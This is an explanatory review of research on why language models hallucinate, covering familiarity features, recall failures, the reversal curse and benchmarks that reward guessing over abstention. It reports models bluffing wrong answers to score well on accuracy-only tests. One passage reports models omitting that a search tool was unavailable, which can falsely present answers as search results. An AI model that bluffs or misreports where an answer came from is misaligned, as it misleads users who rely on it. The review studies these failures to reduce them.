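### Familiar names and the default answer

A model doesn't have to answer every question. Without the usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Any sport is a sensible prediction after those words, whoever Batkin is. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model in the chat format which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

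"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces a model's reply that it can't identify an unfamiliar person to a group of features labeled "can't answer". The chat format activates these features, so abstaining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features and allow the model to answer "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

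To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened or weakened some of the features:

| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | stronger "known answer" features | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | weaker "known answer" features | sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | stronger "unknown name" features | no abstention |
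| A paper by Josh Batson | stronger "known answer" features | a hallucinated answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | much weaker "known answer" features | eventually an abstention |

Two of the study's results help to explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact it needs. When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the unmodified model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the field that other people wrote. When asked for a paper by Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, it said that it couldn't name one with confidence.

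Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. These features seem to respond to a familiar name even if the model lacks the fact being asked for. Once they have suppressed the abstention, the model still has to produce a title, and a famous paper from the right field is a plausible guess. The researcher and the paper are both real, but he did not write it.

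Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. They also had to push the features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects, which suggests they found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiarity signals in open models

Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar signals in Gemma 2. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits each state into a small number of active components. One component responded mostly to known names and another to unknown ones, including "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

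When researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the chat version of the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The model also declined much less often after they altered its weights so that no layer could produce the "unknown" component. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

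The "unknown" component also reduced the attention that later layers paid to the name, so it may make attributes harder to retrieve as well as encourage abstention. The autoencoder had learned its components from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected abstention to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve open models from four families, with up to 14 billion weights, on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented names. Brzezinka used a simple classifier to separate the real names from the invented ones based on the network's state at the end of the question, before the model answered. For the largest model in each family, the classifier scored 0.86 to 0.93 on AUROC, which measures how well it ranks real names above invented ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A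 classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 0.79, so part of the signal may come from spelling.

Of these four models, only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer any questions. The other three each answered all 1,600, including 400 about invented names. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities, so how often it declined depended on the kind of question as well as on familiarity.

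Brzezinka then shifted Gemma-4-12B's states along the direction that separates familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones. Shifting them toward "unfamiliar" raised the abstention rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them toward "familiar" lowered the rate from 73% to zero for obscure and invented athletes, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random shifts of the same size never produced an abstention and often turned the output into nonsense.

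A large artificial change to a signal can show that the signal is able to control an answer, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way. Che and Li (2026) raised this objection in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and tested it on Ferrando and colleagues' components. With the original, very strong setting, they raised abstentions on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then set the "unknown" component to a value near the top of its natural range, which raised abstentions on 400 new questions by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

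They also paired questions about known names with questions about unknown ones and copied the "unknown" component's value from one to the other. This reproduced about 12% of the natural difference in abstention, but the estimate was again too uncertain to rule out no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tried a broader direction, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names. Copying its value from questions about unknown names into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference, but the reverse change removed only 7%. One explanation is that other parts of the network carry the same information and compensate when one part changes.

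These networks therefore carry a clear signal of familiarity, and changing that signal can make a model abstain or hallucinate. But the idea that a single switch controls this behavior is too simple, at least for the small Gemma and Llama models that Che and Li tested. It may also be too simple for Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the changes made to that model were also unnaturally strong.

### Judging whether an answer is available

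Recognizing Karpathy's name is different from being able to list his papers. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the second ability in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. "Feeling of knowing" is a psychology term for the sense that one could answer a question. They asked models, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probability of "yes" with whether the model's answer was right.

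To locate this judgment, the researchers garbled the name in a question, then restored the network's original states one layer at a time and recorded which layers brought the original judgment back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. An earlier study had located stored facts about one-third of the way through. These locations are consistent with the network first retrieving information and later judging whether it is enough, although they come from separate studies.

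Fu and colleagues then trained seven open models on additional facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance.

In another experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87% but lowered its accuracy on other trivia questions from 67% to 55%. The trained model also classified almost every question as answerable, so learning correct new facts had made it more confident about questions it still got wrong.

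Their remedy is to train the judgment separately, using several snapshots of the model taken while it learned the new facts, so that the training covers the same question from before and after the model could answer it. Before any of this training, the model labeled 68% of the new questions it got wrong as answerable. Afterward the figure was 43%, and the model's accuracy was slightly higher than at the start. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

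### Answers that a network contains but doesn't give

A model that gives a wrong answer may still contain the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers inside models that had just given wrong ones. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 factual questions each, on subjects like birthplaces and authors. They counted a failure whenever another word or number scored higher than the first token of the right answer.

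For each failure, they tried to read the correct answer from the middle layers. The simplest of their three methods applies the network's final scoring step to an earlier state, skipping the remaining layers. They counted the answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. For example, a person's correct birthplace had to outscore other people's birthplaces.

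| Method of reading | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Final scoring step applied early | 23–42% |
| The same step with a correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| Classifier trained to pick right answers | 27–31% |
| Control classifier trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real methods agree | 10–16% |

The classifier did much better than its control, so some right answers were partly present. But the three methods often disagreed about which answers were present, so no single figure gives the share of failures in which a model "knew" the answer.

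The final choice depends on the *margin* between the score of the right token, $z_a$, and that of its strongest competitor, $z_b$:

$$M = z_a - z_b .$$

If $M$ is negative, the wrong token is more probable. Ruscio and Thompson adjusted the final state so that it supported the right token as strongly as in a typical correct answer. This made the right token the most probable in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did this in less than 1%. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the adjustment worked in 47–85% of failures.

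These high figures don't mean the models had almost answered correctly. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the adjustment, and it worked no better when the answer had been readable. Even after the adjustment, the eight main models completed the whole answer correctly in only 31–38% of failures, since a model that starts a name with the right token often gets the rest wrong.

Common words start with an advantage. In 67–82% of failures, the average final state already gave the wrong token a higher score than the right one, and it gave higher scores to tokens that are frequent in ordinary text. But removing the part of the state associated with frequency corrected only 2–5% of failures. Frequency therefore seems to be a minor cause of wrong answers compared with the lack of support for the right one.

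The best evidence that a fact was available comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. The researchers copied an internal state from the successful version into a late layer of the failing one, and the first token of the correct answer became the model's top prediction in 56–89% of cases. This happened in at most 12% of cases when the state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failing versions per model, but the difference is large. Small changes in presentation can evidently determine whether a model retrieves a fact it has stored.

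*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in larger commercial models. The researchers tested 13 Google and OpenAI models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model usually gave it correctly after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, with the answer removed. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four different questions about it correctly.

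By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning first. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

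The surrounding text might sometimes have helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia is also a favorable source, since developers almost certainly train on it. The result might not apply to a private person's birthday, which may not be in the training corpus.

### Associations that override a detail

A model can also recall the relevant facts but combine them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which models choose between two similar scientists, given a biography that could fit either and one fact that rules one out. In the paper's simplest example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the deciding fact is that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because so many texts connect him with the theory.

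The paper expresses this competition as a ratio. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ be how common the misleading and the correct associations are in the training corpus, and let $a_s$ and $a_c$ be how strongly each association leads to its answer. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c}\cdot\frac{a_s}{a_c}.$$

If the misleading association is 20 times as common as the correct one and both lead to their answers equally strongly, the wrong answer is at least about 20 times as probable as the right one. The derivation assumes that the question's details favor neither association, so it describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail but doesn't explain why the model ignores it.

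The researchers tested four commercial model families on 2,925 questions, without web search. They also asked separately about the facts needed to choose between each pair of scientists:

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
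| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rate can't be fairly compared with the others'. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings in the full test produced no errors. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts, but mostly failed when they had to recall and compare the facts at the same time.

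Fame alone doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, but in only 45–57% of the errors. A model presumably has more information about a famous scientist, including facts that rule them out. The paper concludes that specific associations, such as a person's link to an award or university, mislead the models. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't count how often these associations appear in the companies' training data, so frequency is still unconfirmed as a cause.

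Asking the same question several times rarely exposes these mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method, which looks for variation between answers, had an AUROC of only 0.53 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The model often repeated its wrong choice, so many of these errors are not confabulations in the narrow sense Farquhar and colleagues use.

The same paper also reports results for 500 everyday questions in which an obvious association suggests the wrong action. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, although the car has to be there too. The error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors show that a strong association can override a detail stated in the prompt, although bad advice isn't necessarily a false claim.

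### Facts learned in one direction

Some associations work in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts. Some put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When they asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Other facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they asked questions such as who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model almost never gave the right name, and it gave that name no higher probability than a random one.

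The order matters because a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The sentence about Barrington trains it to produce the film's title after her name, but not her name after the title. The failure disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, because the model can then use the fact in either direction.

Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the names of those parents, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This test is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often GPT-4's training data states each relationship in each direction.

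A fair test also needs a question whose answer follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B". "Tbilisi is a city" doesn't make Tbilisi the only right answer to "Name a city".

Models can learn both directions if the training text contains both. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found nearly equal accuracy in the two directions after such training. The experiments also indicate that the models had learned inverse relations, such as parent and child, and failed because of word order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by training them on each text both forward and backward, while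 keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The researchers expect the problem to persist in ordinary training, however large the corpus, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in 2026 and found that they still did worse on reversed questions. With multiple-choice questions, however, the models recognized the right answer equally well in either direction. They had apparently stored the facts but struggled to produce them unless the prompt resembled the original text. Reasoning helped most with reversed questions and rare facts, perhaps because it lets a model write down candidate answers and check each one in the direction it learned.

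### What a model stores about its sources

Pretraining doesn't keep a separate record of where each fact came from. If a hundred pages give Einstein's birthday, training on each of them adjusts the same weights, and the model can't later look up which page contributed what. It can learn a source only when the text states it, as in "John of Salisbury wrote that Bernard of Chartres compared us to dwarfs." A page that gives a birthday may not mention its own author or address.

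If a user asks a model without a search tool where it learned something, the model has to generate a plausible source the same way it generates any other answer. The source may be real and may support the claim, but the reply isn't evidence that the model learned the claim there. The attribution can also be wrong, as with Karpathy's supposed paper, where the model associated a researcher with a field but apparently had no reliable link to a paper.

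Word order probably matters for quotations too. A page that introduces a saying with "Einstein said" trains a model to produce the words after the name, while a page that puts the name underneath trains it to produce the name after the words. A model might therefore complete a quotation when given its author but fail to name the author when given the quotation. This may be one reason models in AttriBench did better with famous authors, whose words are more likely to appear in both orders.

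Developers could add a source label to every training document and train the model to give the label when asked. The model would have to learn these labels too, so it would presumably have the same difficulties with rare facts and recall. To show that the labeled document caused the answer, researchers would still have to train another model without that document and compare the two.

### A false quotation made from true parts

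In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot without web search, "Apart from the line about giants, what did Newton tell Hooke about his debt to earlier scholars?" The chatbot replies that Newton wrote, "I have but carried a little further the lamp which others lit."

Newton never wrote this sentence, which is made up for the example, but true texts could supply everything else in the answer:

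| Part of the answer | True text that could supply it |
|---|---|
| Newton as the writer | biographies and histories of science |
| A letter to Hooke | accounts of the real letter |
| Debt to earlier scholars | the real line about giants |
| The image of light | descriptions of Newton's work on optics |
| "I have but" and "which others lit" | letters and books from the period |
| The complete sentence | none |

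As with Karpathy, Newton's name is familiar, so the model is less likely to abstain. The combination of Newton, Hooke and a debt to earlier scholars makes the line about giants very likely, but the user has ruled that line out. The rest of the letter appears in far fewer texts, so the model may not have stored it or may fail to recall it. The model can still produce an old-fashioned sentence on the right theme, one probable token at a time.

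If the user asked again, the model might keep Newton and Hooke but replace the lamp with a path or a ladder. The invented sentence would then be a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

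## Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The chatbot in the Newton example could have replied that it didn't know the rest of the letter. Developers can teach that reply during post-training. Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that guessing persists because developers judge their models mainly by tests on which "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

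### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name a day at random and will be right about one time in 365, so guessing scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The gap grows when the model has partial information. On 1,000 questions where its best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores about 300 points and abstaining scores none.

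Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them must earn the point, so at least one has a probability above zero of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Grading that gives no credit for abstaining can affect a model in two ways. Used as the reward in reinforcement learning, it would directly make the model more likely to guess. Developers also use test scores to choose training data, network designs and training methods, so they may choose a version that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues rely mostly on this second explanation, which is plausible, but they don't document a case in which a company rejected a more cautious model because of its accuracy score.

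### How large a penalty changes the best answer

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. The penalty therefore sets the confidence at which answering starts to pay:

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
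|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

(The 2025 version of the paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.)

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an abstention earns three-quarters of a point and an error earns nothing, a model again scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

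Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's JEE entrance exam has done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and students were told the rule in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same and state the scoring in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. They say a model has "behavioral calibration" if it abstains whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold.

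### What ten popular tests reward

In a *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as these stood in June 2025. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. A response of "I can't find the fault" gets the same zero as a useless repair.

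The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The graders are instructed to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

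Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, also measures calibration, but measuring calibration doesn't replace a penalty for errors. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Ten tests are a small sample, although developers quote many of them when they release a model. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection, HELM, which includes some questions whose listed answer is that nobody can tell. The review is good evidence about what the most visible tests rewarded in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about the tests developers use internally.

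### The same models under different rules

Accuracy can favor the less reliable model, as results on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions show. Kalai and colleagues gave the test to two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions alone, then told the models that only right answers would earn credit and to make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
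|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-mini would have ranked higher, scoring −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

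When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini also scored higher on accuracy. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the added answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

The study's main experiment tested whether scoring models on accuracy discourages the use of a known remedy for hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, giving the first if they did and abstaining if they didn't.

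| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting the study's scores with a one-point penalty from its scores without one.)

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two wrong answers for every right one. Most people who want a reliable source would accept that, but the model's score on a leaderboard would fall from 0.71 to 0.61.

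The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rules in the prompt. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores. With a stated penalty of zero, the rules told the model always to answer, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73. Stating the rules let the same basic method adapt to each way of scoring, so a developer who adopted it would no longer lose points.

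Without the check, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored better by never answering. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage cautious methods. But it changed only the prompts and the procedure for answering, so it doesn't show how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer trained it with stated penalties.

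### Training on facts new to the model

Post-training can also encourage guessing through its examples. If a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that contain facts missing from its pretraining, the model learns to give answers even when it has no stored facts to support them. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. A possible explanation is that the model soon learns how to answer such questions from facts it already has, and only later memorizes the new ones.

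Learning new facts also made most of Fu and colleagues' models worse at judging which questions they could answer. This limits what better grading can do by itself, because the rule $p > L/(1+L)$ helps only if a model has a usable estimate of $p$. A model that has learned to treat almost every question as answerable will overestimate its chances and keep guessing even under a heavy penalty. The damage seems avoidable, since Fu and colleagues undid much of it by training the models' judgment separately.

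### What a hallucination rate is a share of

The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini give three different "hallucination rates", depending on which replies count in the total. When the prompt contained only the question, its wrong answers made up:

- 21% of all questions
- 25% of the questions it did not answer correctly
- 57% of the questions it tried to answer

For o4-mini, the same three figures are 77%, 97% and 79%. A reader who compares one model's 21% with another's 79% may therefore be comparing different quantities.

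*AA-Omniscience* uses the second total. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tool and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that weren't fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The test also has a *net score*, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

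In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of all questions. Only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8.

The best net score on the original questions has since risen to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and then to 44 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A month later, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly.

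| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original questions | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, new questions | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, new questions | at most about 66% | at most about 4% | 4% |

(The limits for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its hallucination rate and from its absence among the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64.)

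Claude Fable 5.2 therefore states a falsehood on about one question in eight. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates much less by either measure, but it gives fewer right answers.

Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a model that always abstains. However, the prompt didn't mention such a penalty, and the model might have answered less often if it had.

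A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate, if it abstains on nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8% on the new questions.

Developers' own reports use other measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It reports the share of new responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to cause hallucinations, and warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

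Published results can also change. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI was still changing some of the model's figures after its release. The card's list of changes includes corrected health scores but no changes to the hallucination results.

A comparison by Anthropic shows that the choice of score still matters for recent models. On factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but added even more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower. The newer model would look better if judged by accuracy alone. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, the tests subtract errors, so at least one leading developer now uses a score that shows when answering more often adds more errors than right answers.

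### What web search removes

Search helps most when a page states the missing fact. Liu and colleagues say that search greatly reduces hallucinations on factual questions because it gives a model access to more of the reference world.

OpenAI measured the errors that remain with search in a 2025 chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | Responses with at least one major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
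|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two error rates are similar for the thinking version of GPT-5, but one counts wrong claims and the other counts responses with a major wrong claim. The model made about seven and a half claims per response, so a 4.5% error rate means roughly one wrong claim in every three responses. Only one response in 21 contained a major one. All four models could search, and the chart has no results with search switched off, so it doesn't show how many errors search removed.

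Some remaining errors occur because a model doesn't search. None of the three assistants that invented a meaning for PGGB had looked it up. *AA-Omniscience* points out that a poorly calibrated model may not use a search tool when it needs one, and that a model also needs some knowledge of a subject, such as its acronyms, to search well. Penalizing errors could therefore make search more useful, since a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge has a reason to search for the missing information.

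A search can also fail. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Leaving it out is only an omission, but a model that presents its answer as the result of a search makes a false claim about where the answer came from.

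Even when the right page is in the prompt, a model can misread it, or follow what it learned in training when the two disagree. Liu and colleagues add that retrieval helps less when the answer has to be inferred, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. European broadcasters tested assistants with search in 2025, and journalists still found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers. Search also cannot find a birthday that no page records, so a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess.

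### Unstated penalties and unfilled gaps

People who ask a chatbot for someone's birthday don't state a penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests, which don't state one either, are more realistic in this respect. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

They reply that without a stated penalty for errors, there is no agreement on how unsure a model should be before it declines to answer. A false weight limit for an elevator can do far more harm than a false meaning for an acronym. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse an error is. If the instructions for each test include its penalty, the same model can do best on all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. A developer could also put the penalty in the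 *system message*, the instructions that software adds before a user's question, so that users don't have to include it themselves.

This is a good argument for using stated rules to compare models, but it doesn't establish how a model will behave when nobody has set a threshold. Researchers still need to test models on realistic questions without one and score each error by the harm it would do. Models also need training to follow the instruction, since stating it is not enough. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday despite the words "if you know", and the four models in the *Nature* study answered too often even when they were told the exact penalty.

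Liu and colleagues object that abstaining doesn't supply the missing knowledge. In their example, a program operates a web page for a user, but its internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it may say that it isn't sure how to finish the task, which avoids a false claim but leaves the task undone.

Kalai and colleagues can accept this, because they set out to reduce false statements, not to give models more knowledge. An abstention is still more useful than a false answer, since the user then knows to look elsewhere. A net score also gives developers a reason to supply the missing knowledge, because a model that always abstains scores zero and can score higher only by answering correctly.

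The objection is stronger when a model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a false date a 95% chance of being right, it will answer even with a penalty of 9, and a consistency check won't stop it if it repeats the same date. Stated penalties can heavily reduce the test score for such an error, but the model will abstain only after further training has made its confidence more accurate.
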